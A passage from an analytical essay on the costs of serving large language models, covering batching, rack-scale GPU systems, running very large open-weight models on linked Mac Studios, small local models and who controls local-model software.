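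Most of that difference has little to do with cluster size. Sixteen users are far fewer than a node can hold, and with 100 users Yuan and Long's figure falls to $9.41. They don't use that figure because each user then gets only six tokens per second, which is slower than most people read. But such a low speed is a sign of a poorly tuned system. The measurements come from one GitHub user's tests with four-bit weights. At that precision, a step for 16 users requires reading about 140 gigabytes, which eight H100s can do in about five milliseconds. Memory bandwidth therefore limits each user to about 190 tokens per second, 11 times what the test achieved. No real system reaches that limit, but a good one should get much closer.

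LMSYS's pairs of nodes are a better baseline. At Yuan and Long's price of $21 per node-hour, their output would cost about $1.36 per million tokens. That is five times the cost on the cluster, but a fifteenth of $21 per million tokens. So spreading the model over many nodes cuts the cost by a factor of about five, and having more users and better software on ordinary servers cuts it by a factor of about 15.

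Software alone can greatly change a chip's performance. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) tracked an AMD chip running DeepSeek's next large model, V4. The chip's output rose more than 100-fold in the first month as AMD's engineers replaced slow stopgap code and got the model's four-bit weights to work. A comparison made in the first week would have been almost useless as evidence about the hardware. Another reason for caution is that Yuan and Long recommend a cheap rival chip and relied on its manufacturer for prices and specifications.

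Their broader point holds for an organization that really has only 16 users. Better software would cut its costs a lot, but it would still have too few requests to run a sparse model efficiently.

### Rack-scale machines

Expert parallelism puts a heavy load on the connections between GPUs. DeepSeek-R1 has about 60 MoE layers, and each needs one exchange to send tokens to the experts and another to return the results. That makes about 120 exchanges per step. In an ordinary server, eight GPUs communicate over Nvidia's NVLink connections at 900 gigabytes per second per GPU. Traffic to other servers goes over a network that is typically 9 to 18 times slower.

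Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 extends the fast connections to all 72 GPUs in a rack. According to Patel, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *InferenceX v2*, such a rack can cost $3.3 million. SemiAnalysis runs a public benchmark of inference hardware, and in May 2026 it tested DeepSeek-R1 on one of these racks, with four-bit weights and about 1,000 tokens each of prompt and answer. Some of the results in SemiAnalysis' *GB200 NVL72 vs B200 on DeepSeek R1 670B* were:

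| Requests at once | GPUs used | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36 | 286 | $10.12 |
| 48 | 36 | 207 | $1.69 |
| 180 | 36 | 164 | $0.53 |
| 2,253 | 44 | 91 | $0.08 |
| 4,301 | 24 | 43 | $0.05 |
| 16,130 | 32 | 18 | $0.04 |

These costs are averaged over input and output tokens, so assigning the full cost to output tokens would roughly double them. They also assume that the operator owns the rack and keeps it fully loaded. The setups at the top of the table give each user very fast answers, and a host with four users who could accept slower answers could spend much less by using fewer GPUs. Even so, the savings level off, with the cost falling by about 90% between 180 and 4,301 requests but by only one more cent between 4,301 and 16,130.

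The setup with 4,301 requests takes a third of a rack and produces about 150,000 output tokens per second, a thirteenth of DeepSeek's average in February 2025. The number of customers needed to fill the batch depends on how they use the service. Someone who gets 20 answers of 500 tokens a day occupies a place in it for about four minutes, so it would take about 1.6 million such people, even if they spread their questions evenly over the day and night. It would take only 4,300 software agents writing code around the clock. As agents become more common, a host should need fewer customers.

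A small host can compete on price without a rack at some speeds. SemiAnalysis ran the same test on B200s, GPUs of the same generation in ordinary eight-GPU servers. The servers cost at most 20% more per token than the rack at speeds up to 75 tokens per second for each user. At 125 tokens per second, they cost almost four times as much, because their slower network could not keep up with the data exchanges. At 250, they were slightly cheaper, because so few requests were in progress that there was little data to exchange.

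The rack's advantage is thus mainly in fast service for many users at once, and it does not appear with every model. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, running DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 200 tokens per second per user costs $1.41 per million tokens on eight-GPU B300 servers and $2.10 on the GB300 rack, which uses the same generation of chips. Two smaller MoE models, MiniMax M3 and Qwen3.5, cost three to five times as much on the rack as on the servers. The racks ran those two models with eight-bit weights and the servers with four-bit weights, so some of that gap may close.

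Nvidia's next rack, Vera Rubin, seems to follow the same pattern. In *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72*, Ibarra, Shan and Nishball (2026) analyze early DeepSeek-R1 results from the cloud company CoreWeave. They calculate that the new rack is about 1.5 times cheaper per token than the GB200 at speeds up to 100 tokens per second, and three times cheaper at 200 to 250.

Patel and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind now combine wide expert parallelism with separate prefill and decode machines, and that much smaller hosts such as Together AI, Baseten and Fireworks do too.

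### Sparser models

Newer models use an even smaller share of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights, or 3.1%, compared with 5.5% for V3, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). With one-byte weights on an H100, the formula that gives 5,400 conversations for V3 would give about 9,800 for V4-Pro.

But DeepSeek also changed how it stores the weights. V4's experts take up four bits per weight instead of eight, which halves the time needed to read them, but current chips do the arithmetic no faster. The break-even batch therefore falls back to about 4,900. V4-Flash, a smaller version that uses 13 billion of its 284 billion weights for each token, has a break-even batch of about 3,300. It has less than a fifth of V4-Pro's weights but needs two thirds as many users, because the break-even batch depends on the model's sparsity rather than its size. The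 smaller model needs far fewer GPUs, however.

V4 also makes it easier to fit a large batch into memory. It merges the keys and values of neighboring tokens, so with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro's KV cache is a tenth the size of the earlier DeepSeek-V3.2's. DeepSeek also rewrote the software for the exchanges between GPUs so that each small group of experts starts work as soon as its own tokens arrive, while others are still in transit. In DeepSeek's tests, this made inference 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast as strong versions without this overlap. DeepSeek has released this code as well.

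By June 2026, Shan and colleagues could serve V4-Pro on a GB300 rack for about $0.16 per million output tokens, at 50 tokens per second for each user. That is about half of what decoding cost DeepSeek in February 2025, even though V4-Pro is more than twice as large as the model DeepSeek was serving then and ran at more than twice the speed. However, the newer figure assumes the operator owns the hardware instead of renting it. Shan and colleagues attribute the rack's performance mainly to wide expert parallelism, and some of their tests had more than 20,000 requests in progress.

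Memory per GPU has grown along with model size, so larger models have not needed more GPUs to hold their weights. DeepSeek-V3 needs nine H100s at its original precision. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has four times as many weights, but Ibarra and colleagues calculate that they fit on six Rubin GPUs at about four bits per weight.

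## A very large open-weight model on a desk: what serving one user costs

Sparse models need thousands of users to be cheap, but a desktop computer with enough memory can still run a very large one for a single user at a comfortable speed, because it reads only a small part of the weights for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) presents a mixture-of-experts model for this use, with 816 billion weights, of which 42 billion are active for each token. It runs on two linked Apple desktops that together cost $44,598, while several hosts sell the model's output for $4.25 per million tokens.

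### Splitting the model between two Macs

The desktops are Mac Studios with the M5 Ultra chip, which Apple (2026) introduced in August. The chip's GPU shares up to 512 gigabytes of memory with the rest of the computer. That is more than six times what an H100 has, but the memory's bandwidth of 1.2 terabytes per second is about a third of an H100's. The 512-gigabyte version went on sale on 28 October from $22,299, according to MacRumors' *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299* (2026).

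At two bytes per weight, Muse Spark Open needs more than 1.6 terabytes of memory. Apple's *Local and Distributed Large LLM Inference with MLX and RDMA* (2026) reports that a four-bit version takes about 493 gigabytes. That would leave 19 gigabytes on one Mac for the KV cache, intermediate results and everything else on the computer, which is too little, so the model needs two Macs.

There are two ways to divide the model between two Macs. In pipeline parallelism, the first Mac computes the first half of the layers and passes the result to the second, which computes the rest. This is simple, but with a single request one Mac is always idle. In tensor parallelism, both Macs work on every layer at once, which helps only if they can exchange results quickly. Geerling reports in *1.5 TB of VRAM on Mac Studio* that a newer way of linking Macs by cable cut the delay per exchange from 300 microseconds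 to under 50. For a model with 60 layers and two exchanges per layer, the old delay would add 36 milliseconds to every token and the new one at most 6.

With four linked Macs, Apple got just over 36 tokens per second from Muse Spark Open, which is faster than most people read. Each token requires reading about 25 gigabytes of active weights. The four Macs could together read that much in about 5 milliseconds, but each token took 28 milliseconds, so most of the time goes to something other than reading weights. Better software may shorten some of that time.

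Meta calls this the first model in its class to run on a desktop with two Macs. Larger clusters had already done something similar. Creative Strategies' *Running a 1T parameter model on a $40K Mac Studio Cluster* describes four Macs running Kimi K2 Thinking, a model with a trillion weights, at about 25 tokens per second. Its author thought the setup was "super cool" but absolutely not worth buying just to run such a model alone, because paying a host per token is cheaper.

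### How long the hardware takes to pay for itself

We can work out how much cheaper from three numbers: the price of the hardware (P), what a host would charge for its monthly output (V), and the monthly electricity bill (E).

months to break even = P / (V − E)

The day after the model's release, ModelIndex.ai's *Muse Spark Open API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed five hosts, all charging $1.25 per million input tokens and $4.25 per million output tokens.

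If the two Macs produced 20 tokens per second without a pause, they would generate 51.8 million tokens in a 30-day month, worth about $220. Apple measured a peak of about 300 watts per Mac with other models, so electricity would cost up to $86 a month at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price that Yuan and Long assume. At the remaining $134 a month, paying off the Macs would take almost 28 years.

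Nobody reads text around the clock. At two hours of use a day, the output is worth $18 a month and the electricity costs $7, so the hardware would take 333 years to pay for itself, and it will be obsolete long before then.

A buyer can do somewhat better by choosing smaller Macs. Pandey (2026) points out in *512GB Mac Studio arrives with a jaw-dropping price* that two Macs with 256 gigabytes each cost less than one with 512. Four 256-gigabyte Macs therefore cost less than two 512-gigabyte ones, with the same total memory and twice as many chips. If the four reach Apple's 36 tokens per second and run nonstop, their output pays for them in a little under 17 years.

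### Agents change the calculation

The figures so far cover only output. Software agents take in far more text than they write, because they read files, web pages and the results of their own commands, and each new request includes the earlier conversation. Hosts charge for all of this input, though four of the five charge only $0.15 per million tokens for input still in their cache.

At each step, a coding agent might read 5,000 new tokens, reread 50,000 cached tokens and write 500. A hosting provider would charge 0.63 cents for the new input, 0.75 cents for the cached input and 0.21 cents for the output, so the output makes up only about an eighth of the bill.

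On a Mac, the earlier tokens need almost no reprocessing if their KV cache is still in memory. New tokens take longer to process than they would in a data center because the Mac can do fewer operations per second. Yuan and Long estimate that the previous chip, the M3 Ultra, does 65 trillion operations per second, and Apple says the M5 Ultra does up to 4.3 times as many, or about 280 trillion. An H100 does 990 trillion. Muse Spark Open needs about 84 billion operations per token, so one M5 Ultra can process at most 3,300 prompt tokens per second. A 65,000-token prompt would take at least 20 seconds, or 10 if two Macs shared the work perfectly.

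Real speeds are lower. If the pair manages 1,000 prompt tokens per second, each step of the coding agent takes 5 seconds of reading and 25 of writing. The results are then:

| Use of the two Macs | Value at hosted prices, per month | Electricity, per month | Time to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output only, two hours a day | $18 | $7 | 333 years |
| Output only, nonstop | $220 | $86 | 28 years |
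| Coding agent, two hours a day | $114 | $7 | 35 years |
| Coding agent, nonstop | $1,372 | $86 | 2.9 years |

The last row is a surprisingly good result for local hardware. Serving a single user is a big disadvantage in decoding but a much smaller one in prefill, because one long prompt can keep the chip busy. Slow prefill is still annoying for someone waiting, but it matters less for an agent working overnight. Even at 250 prompt tokens per second, running the agent nonstop would recoup the price of the Macs in about four and a half years.

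However, the result depends on hosted prices staying at their first-day level. All five hosts charged the same price, which was also the price of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, so competition had probably not had time to affect it. Hosts have room to cut it, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has twice as many weights and slightly more active ones, cost about $0.16 per million output tokens to serve on a fully loaded rack in June 2026. If they halved their prices for Muse Spark Open, recovering the price of the Macs would take just over six years of running the agent nonstop. The calculation also leaves out the Macs' resale value, which would shorten the payback time, and slower decoding in long conversations, which would lengthen it.

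### Why a machine built for one person still wastes capacity

Yuan and Long use two ratios to explain why decoding for a few users is so expensive on existing hardware.

A chip's compute-to-bandwidth ratio is the number of operations it can do in the time it takes to read one byte from memory. This ratio determines the break-even batch. Serving one user of a dense model with four-bit weights takes four operations per byte, so a chip that can do 400 operations per byte has a break-even batch of about 100.

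A chip's compute-to-memory ratio is its arithmetic speed per gigabyte of memory. The buyer needs enough memory to hold the model, and this ratio determines how much arithmetic speed they have to buy with it. DeepSeek-R1 takes about 400 gigabytes at four bits per weight. Enough H100s to hold it can do about 5,000 trillion operations per second, but a single user leaves nearly all of that capacity idle.

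| Hardware | Memory in gigabytes | Operations per byte read | Trillion operations per second for each gigabyte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 80 | 591 | 12.4 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark, a small desktop | 128 | 916 | 0.98 |
| Groq LPU, a chip with very fast built-in memory | 0.23 | 9 | 817 |
| Mac Studio with M3 Ultra | 96 | 80 | 0.68 |
| Mac Studio with M5 Ultra | 512 | about 230 | about 0.55 |
| Skymizer HTX-301, eight-chip card | 512 | 36 | 0.06 |

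All the rows come from Yuan and Long except the M5 Ultra's, which is calculated from Apple's figures and their estimate for the M3 Ultra. The operations-per-byte column uses 16-bit arithmetic for the Macs and the Skymizer card and 8-bit arithmetic for the other chips, so only large differences are very meaningful.

Personal machines with a lot of memory spare the buyer most of the extra compute they would otherwise have to buy to get that memory, but these machines still have far more compute than one user needs for decoding. The DGX Spark has even more compute relative to its memory bandwidth than an H100, because its memory is slow. Very few users can keep a Groq chip busy, but each chip has so little memory that it would take about 1,700 of them to hold DeepSeek-R1.

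By this measure, Apple's new chip is worse than its old one. Arithmetic speed rose by a factor of 4.3 and bandwidth by only 1.5, so about 98% of the M5 Ultra's arithmetic capacity is idle while it decodes for one user. Yuan and Long's ratios only cover decoding, so they would count this capacity as waste, but it is useful in prefill. In Apple's tests, the new chip generated text 1.6 times as fast as the old one and started its answers up to 4.6 times as fast. For an agent that reads ten new tokens for each one it writes, that was probably a sensible improvement.

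### A cheaper chip with less arithmetic

Yuan and Long favor a different design, with little computing power, a lot of ordinary memory and only as much memory bandwidth as a user needs for a tolerable speed. Their example is the HTX-301 from the Taiwanese company Skymizer. It is made with an old manufacturing process, and it uses DDR5, the memory found in PCs, instead of the expensive stacked memory in data-center GPUs.

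They describe two small systems that can hold DeepSeek-R1. A single eight-chip card costs about $19,000 and serves one user at 16 tokens per second. A server with four smaller cards costs about $28,000 and serves two users at 20 tokens per second each. Over two years of nonstop use, the card costs about $20 per million tokens and the server about $12.

A second user lowers the cost per token because the two users can share part of each read. For every token, R1 reads about 8 gigabytes of weights that all tokens use and 10 gigabytes of experts. Two users share the 8 gigabytes but mostly need different experts, so the data read per token falls from 18.5 gigabytes to about 14.5. With a dense model it would fall by half, because the users would share all the weights.

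On the same two-year basis, the pair of Macs would cost about $37 per million tokens and the four smaller Macs about $21, for a slightly larger number of active weights. All of these costs are well above the hosted price of $4.25 and the $0.26 that Yuan and Long calculate for a 96-GPU cluster.

Yuan and Long's figures for the HTX-301 are probably too favorable. Skymizer's chief executive and a product manager helped them with its configurations, parts prices and capabilities, and the speeds are ratings rather than measurements. The $19,000 price also leaves almost nothing for the manufacturer's other costs or its profit. It consists of eight chips at $1,000 each and 512 gigabytes of memory at $20 per gigabyte, which come to about $18,000, plus roughly $1,000 for building the card.

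The card is also a poor fit for agents. It does about 29 trillion operations per second, so it would need at least 13 seconds to process 5,000 new tokens, ten times as long as one M5 Ultra would take at its theoretical best. Yuan and Long suggest pairing the cards with a GPU that handles prefill, which would work but raise the price. Their design makes most sense for an organization that has to keep a model on its own premises, has only a few users and can't justify $350,000 for an eight-GPU server.

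### The memory shortage of 2026

Local users of large models mostly pay for memory, which became scarce in 2026. Yuan and Long report that Apple withdrew the 128-, 256- and 512-gigabyte versions of the Mac Studio during the shortage, leaving a maximum of 96 gigabytes. They concluded in July that a Mac could not run a model as large as R1 and that Macs could not pool their memory. Geerling's cluster contradicts the second conclusion, and the M5 Ultra has since made the first out of date.

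Apple again sells a Mac Studio with 512 gigabytes of memory, but at a much higher price. Geerling gives a pre-shortage price of $11,699 for each of the 512-gigabyte Macs in his cluster, and the new model starts at nearly twice that. TechRadar's *Apple will now sell you a Mac Studio with 512GB of RAM* attributes $15,500 of the price to the memory upgrade, which costs about 3.9 times as much per gigabyte as the same upgrade did in 2025.

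Expensive memory affects a lone user more than a host, because the owner of the two Macs pays for all 493 gigabytes of weights, while a host spreads that cost over everyone in the batch. It also affects the HTX-301. Ordinary memory makes up more than half of Yuan and Long's parts estimate, although they present the HTX-301 as needing none of the scarce inputs because it uses neither stacked memory nor advanced chip factories.

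The shortage also showed that someone who runs a model at home, without needing a host's permission, still depends on a company to sell the hardware. For part of 2026, buyers could not order a new Mac Studio with more than 96 gigabytes of memory from Apple.

### Reasons other than price

Some people will pay more to keep their data at home. Apple advertises "complete privacy", which is accurate for the model itself because prompts and answers never leave the machine. An agent that searches the web or uses online services will still reveal some of what its owner is doing.

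A local model also keeps working when a host or an internet connection fails. On Muse Spark Open's first day, its five hosts' uptime ranged from 86.1% to 100%, according to ModelIndex.ai. Service is unusually unreliable on a model's first day, and customers can switch hosts, so the advantage is modest for most people.

Control over changes to the model may matter more. The owner of a local copy can use the same weights for as long as the hardware lasts, whereas a host can replace or withdraw a model that a customer's product depends on. The developer still has some control through the license. Meta's license has limited commercial terms, which Meta says allow many developers to use the model for free, so a company can't assume that having the file entitles it to every use.

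The cost argument also weakens if a firm already owns the hardware. Creative Strategies points out that four people in an engineering team or production house might each have a Mac Studio for their normal work. If they link the machines at night, the only extra cost is electricity. For two Macs at 20 tokens per second, that comes to about $1.70 per million output tokens, less than half the hosted price. But most people who edit video don't need 512 gigabytes of memory. If the firm has to add it just to run the model, the two upgrades cost $31,000, which is most of the original expense.

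Agents can improve the economics further by running several requests at once, which gives one household a small batch. *Explore distributed inference and training with MLX* (Likhomanenko, 2026), an Apple session for developers, covers request batching on linked Macs. When a model is pipelined across two Macs, even a second request helps a lot, because one machine can work on it while the other works on the first.

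Beyond that, the gain depends on the model. If Muse Spark Open is about as sparse as DeepSeek-V3, eight agents would get less than twice the total output of one. A dense model gains much more from running several agents. Apple also tested a dense model, Mistral Medium 3.5, which has 128 billion weights and fits on one Mac at one byte per weight. Memory bandwidth limits a single agent to about nine tokens per second, but eight agents with short conversations could get up to 75 in total. In *M5 Ultra Mac Studio Review*, Viticci (2026) calls the 256-gigabyte version a dream machine for local agents. That enthusiasm is understandable for someone who keeps several agents busy with a model that fits.

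### An enthusiast who went back to data centers

Most people who want privacy will not spend $44,598. *Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) describes a more typical attempt. Thomas Hegghammer is an academic whose work involves jihadi propaganda, so he had good reason to keep his material off companies' servers. He also hoped to save money and run customized models. In 2024 he spent £1,500 on two used Nvidia gaming GPUs with a combined 48 gigabytes of memory.

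Two years later he calls the effort "a bit of a failure". His local models kept improving, but those in data centers stayed well ahead, and the gap widened when agents arrived in late 2025 because weaker models used tools poorly. The best model he can run at a good speed, Qwen 3.8 with 27 billion weights, could probably do 70% of the tasks he gives to agents, but he can't always tell in advance which 70%. He now uses it mainly for long, simple jobs such as fixing formatting and broken links in 3,000 files of notes.

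For almost everything else he uses large open-weight models from TensorX, a European host that promises not to store his conversations. He trusts it with his taxes, emails and diary, and turns to OpenAI only when those models fail. He estimates that hardware to run the largest of them himself would cost £30,000 to £40,000. He compares local inference to solar panels on private roofs, which he thinks are less efficient than solar farms and mostly benefit people with money. He would rather see privacy-friendly hosts for everyone.

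This is one person's experience, and his GPUs had less than a tenth of the memory that Muse Spark Open needs. His solution also replaces a technical guarantee with a promise, since he can't check what TensorX does with his data. He moved his work back into data centers because of cost and quality, but most of it went to a small host that runs other companies' open models, and only a little went to a leading developer.

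## Small models on laptops and phones: what local use can already cover

The price of hardware is the main argument against running a very large model at home, but it is a much weaker argument against small models, because many people already own a computer that can run one. Most of that computer's capacity still goes unused, but this costs the owner very little. The more important question is whether the small model's answers are good enough.

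### How many questions a local model can answer

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 small open-weight models on about a million questions. The team, from Stanford and the model-hosting company Together AI, counted a model as local if it uses at most 20 billion weights per token. They ran the models on hardware ranging from an Apple desktop to data-center chips. Roughly half the questions were prompts that people had sent to ChatGPT, and most of the others were reasoning problems, mainly in science, mathematics and computing. The rest came from two difficult exams, MMLU Pro and SuperGPQA.

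They checked answers to the reasoning problems and exams against reference answers. For the ChatGPT prompts, an AI judge compared each answer with one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model. The local model passed if it won or tied.

The results below are averages over the four sets of questions. The memory column is a simple calculation that leaves out the KV cache.

| Model | Gigabytes of memory at four bits per weight | Share of questions answered |
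|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2 | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4 | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10 | 67% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60 | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed model | | 80% |

Going from 10 to 60 gigabytes adds only about four points, so a laptop with 16 gigabytes of memory gets most of the benefit. Compressing a model from 16 bits per weight to four lowers its score on the harder questions by about five points.

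The study's headline figure of 88.7% is a less useful guide than the 71% for the best single model. It counts a question as answered if any of the local models got it right, which helps a user only if they know in advance which model to ask. It also counts lucky guesses. On MMLU Pro, which offers ten choices per question, at least one of 20 models guessing at random would be right 88% of the time. By the same measure, the local models as a group beat the best of three leading closed models on three of the four sets, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge that this comes from choosing among more models.

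Even that figure depends on an unconvincing test of chat. GPT-OSS-120B passed on 89% of the ChatGPT prompts, while OpenAI's far more capable GPT-5 passed on only 82%, so the judge probably could not distinguish well between good answers. The study is also inconsistent about which model was the judge. One appendix lists GPT-4o, and another lists Qwen3-235B, which would have been grading its own answers.

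The other results vary a lot by subject. GPT-OSS-120B solved 65% of the reasoning problems and about half of the graduate-level SuperGPQA questions. Even the whole group of local models solved only 41% of the engineering problems in the reasoning set.

But progress has been fast. The best local model of 2023 answered 23% of the questions, and the best of 2024 answered 49%. The 2023 score may be too low, because the study lists that model, Mixtral 8x7B, under the name of its base version, which was not trained to follow instructions. The hardware also changed, from a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory to a Mac with 128 gigabytes. But models improved even at the same size. A year later, Qwen3-8B did nine points better than the 2024 model, Llama 3.1 8B.

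### Energy use at home and in a data center

The study's title refers to a model's accuracy divided by the power it draws. This ratio rose 5.3-fold in two years, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips 1.7. Power is an awkward measure because it doesn't reflect how long an answer takes. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B scores seven times as high as a Mac with Apple's M4 Max chip, but takes 37 seconds per question, compared with 3.5 seconds on the Mac.

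Energy per question is more informative. When each machine handled one question at a time, the Mac used 1.6 to 2.3 times as much energy as Nvidia's B200, a data-center GPU, for the same accuracy. But a B200 in a real service handles many requests together. When it processed 64 at once, its energy per question fell by a factor of 11 to 20, so the Mac used about 28 times as much energy per question with Qwen3-8B and 31 times as much with GPT-OSS-120B.

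Those ratios are rough. The study's figures imply that the Mac's GPU drew about 350 watts running Qwen3-8B but only 170 watts running the much larger GPT-OSS-120B, which is hard to explain. Even if the 350-watt figure is twice the true value, the data-center chip is still more than ten times as efficient.

The Mac's owner has little reason to care, because by the same figures a question uses less than five watt-hours, which costs under a tenth of a cent at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour.

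### Sending easy questions to small models

People can also use a small model for easy questions and a large one for the rest. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day with 80 million questions. A program called a router sent each question to one of four small models on a Mac or to Qwen3-235B in a data center. A perfect router sent 81% of questions to the small models and cut energy use by 80% and cost by 74%, compared with sending everything to the large model. A router that was right 80% of the time saved 64% of the energy and 59% of the cost.

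The simulation makes routing look safer than it is. Those savings are almost exactly 80% of the perfect router's because every misrouted question went to the large model, so mistakes wasted money but never produced a bad answer. A real router will also send some hard questions to a small model, and the user may not notice when the answer is wrong.

According to the study, most of the savings come from using smaller models rather than from running them at home. The cost figures use OpenRouter's prices for the small models, which are what hosts charge to run them in data centers. A host could also route easy questions to small models and run those models in full batches. Routing is therefore a good reason to use small models, but a user needs some other reason, such as privacy, to run them locally.

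### Long tasks are much harder

Nearly all of the study's questions call for a single reply, but an agent may have to take dozens of steps, each depending on the ones before it. A small difference in ability can therefore determine whether an agent is useful. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes, it completes 20 steps without an error 36% of the time. At 99% per step, that rises to 82%.

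The revised study includes a small test of such tasks. On the Mac, a compressed version of MiniMax-M2.5 solved 14% of 165 general assistant tasks and 38% of 80 command-line tasks. GPT-OSS-120B, which had answered 71% of the single questions, solved 28% of the command-line tasks.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues conclude that their main findings broadly carry over to agents, because MiniMax-M2.5 scored only about two points higher on a server with eight H100s than on a Mac. This shows that a Mac can nearly match a server's score when running the same model, although the Mac took about 11 times as long. But the local models failed most of the tasks and the test included no leading closed model, so the result is not evidence that local models are good enough for agent work.

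### How far small models trail the frontier

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a model running on one gaming GPU costing under $2,500 could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. It warned that small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, which lists its findings up to October 2026, has no later estimate for consumer hardware.

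The models people can run at home are a subset of open-weight models, so they trail the frontier by at least as long as the best open-weight models do. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. In May 2026, it put the average for the year so far at four months, a difference in ability similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the best open-weight model as 93 days behind on 3 December 2026.

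The overall gap therefore seems to have stayed about the same. It is wider in some areas, such as cybersecurity, where Epoch AI found a lag of six to seven months in October. Public benchmarks may also understate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on.

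Small models could be falling further behind even if the largest open models are not. The largest open models have grown, while memory for home computers became scarce and expensive in 2026. *The Era of Local AI May Finally Be Here* (Ackerman, 2026) describes new laptops and desktops designed for local models, with up to 128 gigabytes of memory. At four bits per weight, that is enough for a model with about 200 billion weights, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3 or Kimi K3 has.

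Hegghammer considers the 27-billion-weight model on his two GPUs stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025. If so, it was less than two years behind ChatGPT in October 2026. A lag of around a year remains a reasonable guess for consumer hardware, but there is little direct evidence for 2026.

Local models can take over more of today's work even if their lag behind the best models stays constant. Summarizing an email does not get harder each year, so once a small model can do it well, the user doesn't need a better one. Whether the local share of all AI use grows depends on how quickly people move on to harder tasks.

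### When better answers need more computing power

A model can often do better if it reasons for longer or makes several attempts. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, considers what would happen if developers improved performance mainly this way instead of through larger training runs. He cites an estimate that using ten times as much computing power on a task can improve performance as much as using 3 to 10 times as much in training, though the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

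In that case, Ord argues, open weights would matter somewhat less. Suppose a model needs 100 times as much computing power per task to reach its best performance. Anyone could download it for free, but they would still have to pay for that computing power, which would make up most of the cost of using the model at scale. People with more computing power would get better answers from the same model.

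Time is often the limit for small models run at home. A computer that produces 20 tokens per second needs 50 seconds for a 1,000-token answer and about 83 minutes for one that takes 100,000 tokens, though the electricity would still cost very little. If the extra tokens come from separate attempts at the same problem, the computer can save time by processing the attempts as a batch.

Ord gives two more reasons to expect less concentration. Unlike a large training run, inference does not need all its chips in one place, so it can run in many smaller data centers. Higher running costs might also let smaller companies compete, because AI would become less like software, which costs almost nothing to supply to one more customer. DeepSeek's service partly supports this, since about 250 GPUs were enough to run its model efficiently.

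The other point is that some people need only a few very good answers. Someone seeking information about chemical or biological weapons, to use Ord's example, does not have to serve millions of customers and may be willing to spend a lot on one task. Using more computing power per task would then let more models reach the level that person needs. A result in Epoch AI's list suggests that the price can be low. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. A small criminal group could afford that, although it is too expensive for everyday use.

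So Ord's argument implies that open weights do less to give everyone equal access, but it gives little reassurance about misuse.

### Who controls the software for local models

People who run models themselves still need somewhere to find them and a program to run them. One widely used program is llama.cpp, which Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 to run Meta's Llama model on ordinary processors. Popular applications such as Ollama and LM Studio build on it. Lee, Li and Widder (2026) examined 7,681 changes to llama.cpp's code up to March 2026 and argue in *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* that local use moves control to new central points.

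The most important is Hugging Face, a company that runs the main website for sharing open-weight models. In February 2026 it hired Gerganov and the core team. Its engineers had already helped build the tools for getting a model and running it. A script converts files from Hugging Face's format into GGUF, the format llama.cpp reads, and llama.cpp can download models directly from the site. Users can get models elsewhere, but llama.cpp downloads from Hugging Face by default.

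Chip makers have influence too. Nvidia's share of the changes to llama.cpp's Vulkan code, which is meant to work on GPUs from any manufacturer, rose from almost nothing to about half by 2026. One of the changes added a feature that works only on Nvidia hardware. Model developers do little of the work. For the typical model family, the developer contributed no changes, so a new model may not run until the core team or volunteers add support.

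This gives Hugging Face and the core team influence over which models people find, how soon those models work and which chips they run well on. The company could also promote some models over others or remove a file from its site. But Lee and colleagues mostly document the capacity to steer users and give no example of Hugging Face using it against them. A count of code changes is also a weak guide to how important each one is.

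Hugging Face has much less control than a host does. It does not receive the prompts people type into models on their own computers, and it cannot alter or withdraw copies they have already downloaded. llama.cpp's license still lets anyone copy and change the code, so other developers could continue it independently. Finding people to maintain it would be an obstacle, since Gerganov's company had early investors but no lasting source of money before it joined Hugging Face. Lee and colleagues recommend public funding for this kind of software.

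Many people will use a local model without choosing it, because it comes with their device. In 2025, Apple's built-in model had about three billion weights and could summarize notifications and rewrite text. Apple also let app developers use it for free. Google's Gemini Nano summarized recordings and warned of scam calls on Pixel phones, and Microsoft's Phi Silica rewrote and summarized text on some Windows laptops. These modest tasks suit small models, and the text can stay on the device. But the company that makes the operating system chooses the model and can replace it in an update, so it has far more control over the model's behavior than Hugging Face has over a model someone has downloaded from its site.

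## The OpenRouter market: how many firms can serve models cheaply

Tasks too hard for a laptop go to a data center, and DeepSeek's figures suggest that an efficient data center service can be fairly small. If so, many companies should be able to host the same open-weight model at similar cost. The aggregator OpenRouter is a good place to check this, because it sells access to competing hosts of the same model and publishes their prices.

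### From 27 hosts to 90

Demirer and colleagues collected data for July 2023 to December 2025 from OpenRouter's public pages, partly through the Internet Archive. They had prices and total traffic for each model and, from April 2025, separate figures for each host. They checked some of their findings against customer records from Microsoft's Azure cloud.

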